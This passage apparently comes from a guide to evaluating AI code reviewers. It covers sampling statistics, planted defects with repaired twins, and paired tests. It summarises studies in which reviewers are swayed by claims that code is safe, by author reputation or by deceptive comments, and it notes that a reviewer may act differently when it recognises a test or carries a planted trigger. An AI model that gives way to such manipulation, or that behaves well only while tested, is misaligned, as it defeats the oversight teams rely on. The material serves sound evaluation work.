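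Even when kappa is high, analysing AI verdicts as if people had given them can lead to wrong conclusions. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges, which agreed well with the raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (kappa = 0.66, in a version for graded scores). But the AI scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated the essays about being busy. When Arawjo used the sample to correct the AI scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples and found a significant difference in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance alone.

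A code team would face the same problem if it used AI verdicts to compare newcomers' changes with those of established developers. A higher flag rate for newcomers could come from worse code or from a skewed reviewer. A team looking for skew can learn more from the correction in each group, which is the difference between the human and AI flag rates, than from the corrected flag rate. If people flag 9 percentage points more of the established developers' changes than the AI does, but no more of the newcomers' changes, the AI reviewer is more lenient than people are with established developers.

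Prediction-powered inference is much less useful for finding missed defects. Every approved change has the same AI verdict, so the verdicts can't be used to tell bad approvals from good ones, and the estimate depends entirely on the human sample. A reviewer that also reports a probability of failure might help, if it gives higher probabilities to the defective changes it approves than to the sound ones.

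### When people disagree with each other

All of these comparisons use human verdicts as the standard, and people often disagree about code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers independently classified 60 pieces of AI review feedback, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 18 findings from an automated check were genuine. They were unanimous on six, and their multi-rater kappa was 0.13. *VeeReview* (2026) tested a tool that assesses pull requests written by AI agents. The tool did not reach the planned level of agreement with human raters, but the raters' kappa with each other was only 0.154, so their disagreement may explain the result as much as the tool's errors do.

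These samples are small, and judging a review comment is not quite the same task as deciding whether to merge a change. METR's evidence is closer to an actual verdict. Maintainers in its study reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. The set-up may explain some of the rejections, since the maintainers could not run the usual automated checks and were looking at old issues. On average, they rated the changes as about 90% of the way to being ready, which suggests that many of the rejections were about finishing touches.

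People agree more when they have a fixed rule to apply. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automated checks correctly captured the contribution rules of software projects. They agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.72. A team that asks auditors "does this change let anyone act without permission?" will probably get more consistent answers than one that asks "would you merge this?", but it will learn about only one kind of defect.

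Having a second person judge some of the same changes also helps. If two people reach a kappa of 0.45, an AI reviewer that reaches 0.44 with them agrees about as well as another colleague would. METR similarly divided the acceptance rates of AI-written changes by its human baseline of 68%, so an AI whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would count as reaching half the human level.

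Human error affects McNemar's test less than it affects kappa, but it still matters. Most changes are sound, so a person who flags too freely will mostly flag sound changes, which will then count as flagged only by the human. B's split of 3 to 21 shows that B is more lenient than the auditors, but not who is right. The team could give the 24 disputed changes to a third person without revealing which verdict came from the AI.

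Where the disagreements occur can also help explain them. About 5% of the example team's pull requests touch the login code, so a sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If the auditors are equally strict about all code, about one of the 21 changes that only they flagged should be a login change. If eight are, either B is weak on login code or the auditors are especially strict about it, and eight changes are few enough to read carefully to find out which.

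None of this helps with the 164 changes that neither the AI nor the auditors flagged. If both overlook the same kind of flaw, they agree, which raises percentage agreement and kappa.

### Planted defects and repaired twins

A planted defect avoids that problem because the team knows the defect is there. The team adds a flaw to a realistic change, for example by deleting the permission check from a new page for editing invoices. It also prepares a repaired twin, the same change with the check in place. The AI reviewer judges the two versions separately. Both versions should pass the automated tests and have the same title and description, since wording alone can alter a verdict. If the reviewer keeps notes from earlier reviews, the team must keep it from seeing its verdict on one version when it judges the other.

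Testing with planted defects takes far fewer reviews than random audits because each planted defect tests the miss rate directly. With the same settings as in the previous section, NIST's formula requires 29 planted defects to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, compared with about 1,200 audits of ordinary approvals. With 30 defects, the team could raise the alarm if the reviewer misses 10 or more. A reviewer that catches 80% of defects would miss that many about 6% of the time, and one that catches 60% would do so about 82% of the time.

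The team can also choose which weakness to test. Suppose 15 of the 30 defects are missing permission checks, and the reviewer misses 12 of those 15 and none of the others. A reviewer that caught every kind of defect 80% of the time would miss 12 or more of those 15 about once in a million tests. But the team can only test for weaknesses that someone has thought of. If it planted no missing permission checks, the same reviewer would get a perfect score.

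The repaired twins are there to catch a reviewer that objects to everything. Jin and Chen used this design in March 2026, in the study mentioned earlier in which GPT-4o rejected more correct programs after a change of prompt. The pairs of programs came from three public collections of programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), and the five models that judged them could not run the code. One prompt requested only a yes or no, a second added an explanation, and a third, the full prompt, also requested a corrected program if the answer was no. The results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, were as follows:

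| Model | False-flag rate, yes or no only | False-flag rate, full prompt | Miss rate, yes or no only | Miss rate, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. With the full prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and missed fewer bugs. On a test of only planted defects, GPT-4o with the full prompt would have scored perfectly, even though it rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct programs.

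The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. For example, Llama's miss rate on QuixBugs rose from 27.5% to 30% with the full prompt, and asking Mistral's model for only an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of cases the reason was a supposed error in the program's logic, and in another 14% it was failure to meet a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the rejections may be defensible, because a task description can have more than one reasonable reading and the tests that define a correct program may be incomplete. These problems are unlikely to account for false-flag rates of 70% or 80%.

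Running the code removed many of these errors. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the existing tests and on extra ones GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the fix behaved identically or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average false-flag rate across the five models on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Miss rates rose slightly in most cases, since a buggy program can pass incomplete tests.

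Twins also help with scoring, because a reviewer may flag the defective version for a reason unrelated to the planted flaw. If it flags the repaired twin too, that is probably what happened. A reviewer can also be right to reject the defective version but misdiagnose the flaw. When GPT-4o rejected a buggy HumanEval program under the full prompt, its explanation described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59% of the time, though GPT-4o did the grading itself. The strictest scoring would count a catch only if the reviewer flags the defective version, names the planted flaw and approves the twin.

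### Using defects from the project's own history

A team can test a reviewer on real bugs instead of inventing defects. Pereira and colleagues built their benchmark from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects along with the changes that fixed them. For each fix, they found the last edits to the affected lines and traced them to the pull request that had introduced the bug. They kept only bugs that came from a single pull request and that an AI model judged to be visible in the code. This left 584 cases, and they tested reviewers on 174 of them.

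The best set-ups, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known defects. The GPT-5.2 set-up found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium-severity ones. These models are about a year behind the current ones, which would probably find more. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. Developers who rated it by its comments would have had no reason to suspect this, which is a good argument for testing with known defects.

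A team can do the same with its own repository by taking recent bug fixes, finding the pull requests that caused the bugs and having the AI reviewer judge them again. Pereira and colleagues used the fixes only as a reference for scoring, but a team that wants twins could also apply each fix to the original pull request and have the reviewer judge the result. The AI reviewer may have approved some of these pull requests the first time. Bugs it caught then never got into the code, so a test set from recent history will contain too many of the bugs it tends to miss. Its catch rate will look lower than it is, though the set can still show whether the reviewer has changed.

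### How a planted test can mislead

Invented defects are often easier to find than real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs when it answered yes or no, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 missed about two-thirds of the defects in real pull requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Jin and Chen counted any rejection as a catch, while Pereira and colleagues required a comment about the known defect. But the programs also differ greatly, since a HumanEval problem is a single short function with a description of what it should do, while a real pull request can span many files and have no such description.

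Researchers who plant defects also tend to choose noticeable ones. Tufano and colleagues deliberately avoided bugs that crash the program, but two independent developers still rated the planted flaws more severe on average than the other problems people found in the same programs (2.2 against 1.8 on a scale of 1 to 3). The 80% in the earlier calculation is therefore a catch rate for the planted set only. The team can use it to see whether the reviewer has got worse at finding defects of that kind, but not to estimate how many real defects get through.

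Public defects may also have appeared in a model's training data. Of the 174 cases that Pereira and colleagues used, 63 come from the popular web framework Django, whose bug reports and fixes are all online. A model that saw them in training might recognise a bug without being able to find a similar one in unfamiliar code. Neither Pereira and colleagues nor Jin and Chen measured how much this matters. Defects from a private repository are safer, and a team has good reason to keep them private if it wants to reuse them in an anchor set, which the reviewer judges again at intervals.

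The reviewer might also recognise that it is being tested. A careless test would be easy to spot, such as thirty small changes that arrive in one afternoon from an account with no history, each with a single textbook flaw. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but if the reviewer took more care than in its daily work, its catch rate would be higher than on real changes. A reviewer that someone had tampered with could behave well during the test.

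The team can make the test harder to recognise by spreading the planted changes over several weeks, using established accounts and matching the size and style of ordinary pull requests. It also has to keep them from being merged, for instance by requiring approval from someone who knows about the test. Blind human review of real changes can check the result. If the AI reviewer catches 80% of the planted defects but people keep finding serious flaws in a random sample of its approvals, either the planted defects are too easy or the AI reviewer is treating them differently.

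## Experiments that change the context and keep the code the same

A paired test can show whether an AI reviewer would give the same code a different verdict under another author's name or with another description. Planted defects show how often the reviewer misses a flaw, but they don't show this effect of context. In a paired test, the team has the reviewer judge a change twice with one detail of the context altered, and repeats this for many changes. Because the code is the same both times, nobody has to know which verdict is right, so the team can use ordinary pull requests from its own history.

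### Separating the effect from the model's randomness

Suppose a team runs 400 past changes through its reviewer twice, once with a long-standing maintainer's name on them and once with a newcomer's:

| | Newcomer's name: flagged | Newcomer's name: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's name: flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Maintainer's name: approved | 26 | 334 |

The verdict differs on 36 changes. The reviewer flags 26 of them only under the newcomer's name and 10 only under the maintainer's, a gap of 16 flags, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.01 for this split.

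Some of the 36 differences are random, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. To find out how often this happens, the team has to repeat the reviews with the name unchanged. If 20 of the 400 verdicts differ between two such runs, then about 20 of the 36 differences are random. Random differences should go either way about equally often, so roughly 10 are flags against the newcomer and 10 are flags against the maintainer. The remaining 16 are all flags against the newcomer.

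Repeated runs can also reveal effects that cancel out. If the newcomer's name turned 8 approvals into flags and 8 flags into approvals, the split would be 18 to 18 and McNemar's test would find nothing. But the two names would still produce 36 differences, compared with 20 between identical runs. In general, if the reviewer flags a particular change with probability p under one name and q under the other, then

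[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The first bracket is the chance that two reviews under different names disagree, and the second is the average chance that two reviews under the same name disagree. The difference between them is a square, so shifts in opposite directions on different changes add up instead of cancelling. In the example it averages 9% − 5%, or 4%, which the team would also see if the verdict depended entirely on the name for 16 of the 400 changes and not at all for the rest.

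Because the reviewer's verdicts vary randomly, the team needs about 440 changes for an 80% chance of detecting this 4-point gap at the 5% level. About 200 would be enough if the reviewer always gave the same verdict on the same input. The choice of changes matters too, since a change that the reviewer already flags every time can't be flagged more often. Borderline changes are the most sensitive, but a test that uses only those will exaggerate the effect on ordinary work.

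### Telling a model that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on real security flaws. They took 250 pairs of files from open-source projects, each containing a file with a publicly catalogued vulnerability and its repaired version. Three vulnerable files were empty placeholders, which left 497 files. Half of the files were longer than about 700 lines, and the typical repair changed only five lines.

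Six models judged every file under five versions of the prompt. A neutral version gave no hint. Two versions suggested that the code was vulnerable, one weakly and the other by naming the type of flaw. The last two suggested that it was safe, again one weakly and the other by ruling out specific types of flaw. The instructions and the answer format stayed the same. The table compares the neutral prompt with the strong claim of safety:

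| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
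| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to 9. Each model judged each file only once per prompt, so some of the changed verdicts are random, but randomness can't explain a drop that large. The drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was much smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, Alexopoulos and colleagues used a test that treats the two sets of verdicts as if they came from different files. McNemar's test, which accounts for both verdicts being on the same file, would probably have been more sensitive.

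The weak claim of safety had much less effect on most models. It lowered detection by less than two percentage points for four of them, but GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to 14.6%. Hints that the code was vulnerable hardly changed the rates of the five models that already flagged nearly every file. Haiku's rate had room to rise or fall, and it changed erratically. A weak hint of a vulnerability lowered it to 43.7%, while a strong one raised it to 83.4%.

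Under the neutral prompt, the models flagged repaired files nearly as often as vulnerable ones. Some of the flags on repaired files were justified, since a repaired file can contain other bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of these flags and found that a quarter of them, and more than half of those from Opus, pointed to a real bug. The rest were mistakes, most often because the model had overlooked a safety check in the file or made a false claim about what the code did. In one case, Opus reported an overflow in the image-processing program ImageMagick because it mistook the order of a conversion and a multiplication.

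The models also gave the wrong reason for many of their correct flags. Two of the researchers compared the models' explanations with the actual repairs. Under the neutral prompt, between 46% (Opus) and 71% (Haiku) of the explanations for flags on vulnerable files were about something other than what the repair fixed.

The two newest models identified slightly more of the known flaws after the strong claim of safety than under the neutral prompt. Under the neutral prompt, Opus flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and gave the right reason for 54.0% of those flags, so it identified the known flaw in about 52% of the files. After the claim of safety, it flagged fewer files but gave the right reason for 61.5% of its flags, so it identified the flaw in about 55% of the files. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 41% before the claim and 44% after. The claim therefore seems to have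 removed mainly flags that gave the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, identified only 8 of the 247 known flaws after the claim.

A team whose reviewer controls merging should still worry about losing flags that mark vulnerable changes for the wrong reason. Such a flag holds up the change until someone looks at it, and that person may find the real problem.

### Authors, stakes and earlier verdicts

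A sentence that rules out a type of flaw is a crude cue, and few pull requests would come with one. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested information that reviewers commonly receive. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and a benign counterpart for each, plus more than 2,200 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. They varied three things, each in two wordings:

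- The author was either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, or a newly hired junior developer. In the second wording, the author was a long-time contributor or a first-time contributor with a rejected contribution elsewhere.
- A sentence about the stakes mentioned either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a security breach. The second wording asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, or to identify violations of them.
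- An earlier automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable. In the second wording, the code had passed or not passed its checks before merging.

The table shows how many percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions each model flagged with the alarming version than with the reassuring one, using the first wording:

| Model | Junior author instead of expert | Breach instead of delays | Marked vulnerable instead of safe |
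|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

The author's reputation had a large effect on the five open models and little on the three commercial ones. The stakes affected every model in the same direction. The effect of an earlier verdict varied most, and for Mistral's model its direction depended on the wording. The model flagged fewer vulnerable functions when a previous analysis had marked them "vulnerable" than when it had marked them "safe". But it flagged 21.6 points more when the code had failed its checks than when it had passed. A team can't assume a result for one phrase will hold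 for another with nearly the same meaning.

Shahriar and colleagues also ran a neutral prompt, which shows how much each half of a pair contributes to the gap. Compared with this baseline, the sentence about breaches barely changed detection on average, while the sentence about delays lowered it by 25 points. This matters for any team that has asked its reviewer to avoid false alarms so as not to hold up development. With the second wording, most of the gap came from the request to identify violations, which raised detection by 16 points. The request to verify compliance lowered it by less than 4.

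The models' false-flag rate rose and fell almost exactly with their detection rate, so catching more vulnerable functions did not mean they had become better at telling them from sound ones. Across all models and cues, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.99 points of extra false flags. About half of the flagged functions were vulnerable, the same share as in the whole set. When GPT-5.2 was told that an expert had written the code, it flagged nine vulnerable functions it had previously missed, but it named the actual flaw in only two. It was partly right about two more and clearly wrong about the other five.

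Some of these responses may be reasonable. A reviewer that weighs the harm from false alarms should object less readily when that harm increases, and a failed check is evidence about the code. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models used the context as a shortcut, because a closer look at the code would have found more flaws without adding false flags. This rules out a closer look, but the models could still have expected junior developers to write worse code, since greater initial suspicion raises both detection and false flags. Such a reviewer is still skewed, and many teams would not want that even if the expectation were accurate.

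The small author effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why repeated runs matter. Claude flagged 12 vulnerable functions only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the expert's. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two real effects that nearly cancel out. But random variation would also produce 27 changed verdicts with a near-even split, and counting how many verdicts change between identical prompts is the way to tell which explanation is right. When they repeated the experiment three times on a smaller set of 360 functions, the author effect was indistinguishable from zero for both Claude and GPT-5.2. It also reversed direction for both when they set the models' randomness to zero. These results help correct the reading of GPT-5.2's single full run, where the 23-to-5 split looks conclusive by itself.

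The effect of the author's reputation also depended on the kind of flaw. Reputation shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that a reader can find only by following values or the program's state through the code, such as a possible division by zero. The average was 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the models are less certain about the first kind, so a small influence is enough to change the verdict.

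### What a forced choice adds

*Bias in the Loop*, the audit mentioned earlier that attached misleading notes to unchanged programs, covers twelve such cues. The judge in that study chose the better of two candidates, one correct and one incorrect, and the note always favoured or described the first. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, so that the first candidate was correct in half of them. This makes it possible to see how often the judge picked the first candidate when it was right and when it was wrong. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code, the results on programming problems were:

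| Note about the first program | Judge picks it when it is correct | Judge picks it when it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Has a confident tone, unlike the second | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Is a refined version of the second | 86.9% | 83.2% |
| Is longer and more detailed | 30.4% | 27.9% |

With the note about tone, the judge picked the first program more than 90% of the time, whether or not that program worked. If the researchers had tested only pairs with the correct program first, they would have recorded a rise in accuracy from 61% to 93% and might have recommended the note as an improvement.

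To save money, the strongest judge, a GPT model, was tested with only one version of the note, which makes its results harder to interpret. When choosing between two unit tests, it picked the correct one 77.5% of the time without a note, but only 62.5% of the time with a note that credited the correct test to a well-known model and the other to an anonymous system. The judge may have been biased against the well-known name, or the note may have made it worse at the task in general. Testing it with the credits swapped would have distinguished between these explanations.

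The same notes would probably affect a code reviewer less. When a judge has to name a winner but can't tell the candidates apart, any cue can decide its choice. A reviewer that sees a single pull request can fall back on its usual standard.

### Why false comments had almost no effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and gave them to eight models with and without deceptive comments. A typical comment cited an invented ticket number and claimed that the security team had already audited the line in question. The executable code was identical in both versions.

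Detection changed by at most 5 percentage points in either direction for every model. With the comments, Claude Opus 4.6 missed one vulnerability that it had found without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed four that it had found without the comments and found four that it had missed. The smallest p-value among the eight models was 0.22.

For the commercial models, this is close to what Shahriar and colleagues found when they changed the author. The gap was under 5 points for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. The two studies conflict on the open models and on claims about earlier checks. Both tested Llama 3.3. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, its detection rate differed by 41 points depending on whether an earlier analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable, but Thornton's comments about a successful audit lowered it by only one point.

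Several design differences help explain this, the first being where the claim appeared. Thornton put it in a comment inside the code, where the model could compare it with the line it described. The other two studies put it in the request itself. Developers train models to follow the instructions of the person who gives them a task and to be more careful with text inside the material, and Thornton suggests this training as one reason for the result. A pull request description falls between the two, since the code's author writes it but the reviewer may receive it alongside the task.

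Thornton's programs were also easier. Most had between 15 and 60 lines, and conventional analysis tools could detect every vulnerability. When the code had no comments, the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, so few verdicts were borderline enough for comments to change. This explanation fits the open models less well, because they found only 53% to 72% and could have missed many more.

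The size of the study matters more for those models. Llama 3.3 lost 12 detections and gained 11 when Thornton added the comments. With 23 changed results, a split would have to be at least 17 to 6 to be significant, a net loss of 11 detections out of 100. The study can therefore rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o-mini's, but it could easily miss a loss of 5 or 8 points. The three open models changed their answers on 22 to 29 of the 100 programs, but Thornton ran each combination only once, so we can't tell whether these changes were random or the comments helped with some programs and hurt with others.

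The studies also counted detections differently. Thornton recorded a detection when the response contained a keyword for the right type of vulnerability, and did not measure false flags. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted any flag on a vulnerable file, whatever the reason. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about the strongest models. As calculated above, the Claude 4.5 models named the known flaw about as often with a claim of safety as without one, and mostly dropped flags that gave the wrong reason. Thornton's scoring would have excluded most of those flags in both conditions and found little change. But a keyword can appear in a response that dismisses the problem, so the verdict can change even when the keyword count doesn't.

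Thornton's study shows how easily a comparison can mislead when it doesn't use the same programs in both conditions. More elaborate deceptions, such as fake review records with named reviewers, appeared to raise detection by 2 to 11 points, but the improvement disappeared when Thornton compared the same programs with and without the deceptions. Thornton had tried them on only the first 30 programs, which included none of the difficult Java ones. When the programs had no comments, the commercial models found 98% of the vulnerabilities in those 30 and about 90% in the other 70.

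### When the code differs as well

The gender study by Janzen and colleagues, in which AI reviewers approved more of women's code than of men's, is easy to mistake for a paired test, but its 59 participants wrote different programs. The approval rates by provider were:

| Provider | Women's code | Men's code | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84.6% | 81.9% | 2.7 | 0.76 |
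| OpenAI | 76.9% | 72.8% | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 | 0.10 |
| Groq (Llama models) | 52.6% | 36.2% | 16.4 | 0.04 |

The reviewers saw only the code, with no information about its author, so they can only have responded to something in the programs, such as structure or comments. The unit tests are a weak check on quality. Women's programs passed slightly less often (38.5% against 43.1%), but more than half of all the programs failed, and the tests didn't measure readability, which the reviewers also had to judge. It would be fairer to compare women's and men's programs separately among those that passed and those that failed, though this still wouldn't be a paired test.

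The p-values are also too low. Eleven models reviewed each of the 97 submissions, for a total of 1,067 reviews. Groq's two models produced 78 reviews of women's code and 116 of men's. A chi-square test on 41 approvals out of 78 and 42 out of 116 gives exactly the 4.45 that Janzen and colleagues report for Groq, so they must have treated each review as an independent observation. But two reviews of the same program aren't independent, since both models will probably reject a program with an obvious bug.

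A common correction divides the chi-square value by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviews per program and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same program. With two reviews per program, Groq's result stops being significant at the 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.16. The overall gap of 7.7 points, with eleven reviews per program, stops being significant at about 0.09. Verdicts that depend at all on the code would normally be more correlated than that. Even without the correction for correlation, Groq's p-value was the lowest of four, and multiplying it by four to account for this raises it to 0.16.

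In another experiment, Janzen and colleagues used controlled prompts that asked models to solve five programming tasks in stereotypically masculine or feminine wording, sometimes with an introduction from "Jack" or "Sarah". AI reviewers then judged the resulting programs. The feminine prompts also asked for brief comments and led to longer programs that scored better on an automated measure of maintainability, so a difference in approval could reflect the programs themselves.

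Only one part of the experiment held the code fixed. It gave the same programs to a reviewer with the persona of "Jack", one with the persona of "Sarah" and one without a name. Sarah was stricter than Jack on OpenAI's and Groq's models, while Anthropic's models gave identical verdicts under all the personas. The prompt also described Jack as focused on efficiency and Sarah as focused on maintainability, so the personas differed in more than name. The result concerns the reviewer's persona and has no bearing on how the reviewer treats male and female authors. To test that, a team would have to submit the same pull request under many author names, so that the result doesn't depend on associations with one of them.

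### Testing many wordings at once

A team that doesn't know which details matter may want to test many of them. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied who the code was for, such as "a financial institution" or an organisation "run by Uyghurs". The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of the code. In 91% of 85 checks, it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable.

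Without any added wording, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also found significant increases when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The company considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given it negative associations with these topics, which affected its code.

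Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because the company gave a figure for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other mentions of Tibet. Uren assumed that those results were less striking.

The objection has a statistical side, which applies even if CrowdStrike chose its example in good faith. At the usual 5% level, about 6 of 121 wordings would appear significant by chance if none had any effect. The highest rate is especially likely to be inflated by chance. Each wording produced 250 programs, so with a true rate of 19%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. One particular wording has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching 27.2% by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 121 does is about 11%, and the highest rate would typically be 25% or 26%.

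The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 120 wordings compared to a baseline, each would need a p-value below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no higher than 0.05 × k/120, where k is its position in the list. Everything up to that position counts as a finding, and on average no more than 5% of findings should be false. CrowdStrike does not mention using either correction.

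Its results are still probably not due to chance alone. The wordings it names as significant concern closely related topics, whereas chance findings would be scattered across the list. A smaller version of the model showed the same pattern, often more strongly. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused, so it clearly reacted to some of these words. The 11% may also be too high, because every wording used the same 50 tasks. If some tasks almost always lead to vulnerable code and others almost never do, the rates vary less by chance than the calculation assumes. By comparison, Shahriar and colleagues found a significant effect in 133 of 144 tests, where chance alone would have produced about 7.

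A long list of wordings works best as a first round. The team can then use new tasks to retest the one or two that look worst, which leaves only one or two comparisons to correct for. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 19% to 27.2%, it would need about 410 new programs with the wording and 410 without. It should expect a smaller effect the second time, because the worst result of a first round is usually partly due to luck. Grouping the wordings in advance also helps, because a single comparison between everything that mentions Tibet and everything that doesn't uses far more data than the one about industrial control systems.

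CrowdStrike tested how DeepSeek-R1 writes code, not how it reviews code. A model that writes worse code for a Tibetan organisation might also overlook more flaws in that organisation's pull requests, or it might flag too many. A team could find out by having the model review the same changes in copies of a repository that differ only in which customer the documentation names. The team would still have to guess which names to try. CrowdStrike could guess well because the Chinese government's sensitivities are public knowledge, but someone who plants a trigger can choose a word that nobody would think to test.

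## Using other models and static analysers as a second opinion

People can check only a sample of an AI reviewer's verdicts, but a second AI reviewer can judge every pull request, so people can read only the cases where the two disagree. In the example team, the first reviewer approves 1,758 changes a month, 12 of them defective. Suppose the second reviewer also misses 20% of defects and flags 10% of sound changes, and the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. It will then flag about 10 of the 12 missed defects and 175 of the sound changes the first reviewer approved. About one in 19 of these disagreements is a real defect, compared with one in 150 approvals picked at random.

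The kind of defect the first reviewer misses can also reveal a skew. If it fails to flag 12 of the 15 missing permission checks but catches every other defect, every real defect among the disagreements is a missing permission check. Reading all 184 disagreements at 20 minutes each would take about 60 hours, whereas the random audit described earlier took 400 hours and could show only that the reviewer had weakened.

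### When both reviewers miss the same defects

All of this depends on the second reviewer catching what the first one misses. If the two miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a defect is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their errors are unrelated, 4% of defects get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), and the second reviewer catches only 40% of the defects that the first one misses. Such a correlation would arise if one defect in nine were of a kind that no model catches, and each reviewer missed a tenth of the others at random.

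A team would have trouble noticing this from the disagreements. If the reviewers' false flags also correlate at 0.5, the number of disagreements falls from 184 to 92, but one in 19 is still a real defect. The team can't tell from that rate whether it is finding most of the missed defects or fewer than half. And if both models miss the same permission-check defects, the changes containing them never appear among the disagreements.

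### How strongly models' errors correlate

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the measurement closest to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude, in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 then reviewed them with the same prompt. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. Both missed 65, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses works out to 0.31.

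One review by each model found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But in a comparison covering 145 errors, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair (76 compared with 82), so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The 0.31 is also rough, because only a third of the errors were in code and an automatic matcher could credit a comment that pointed to the right line but described a different problem.

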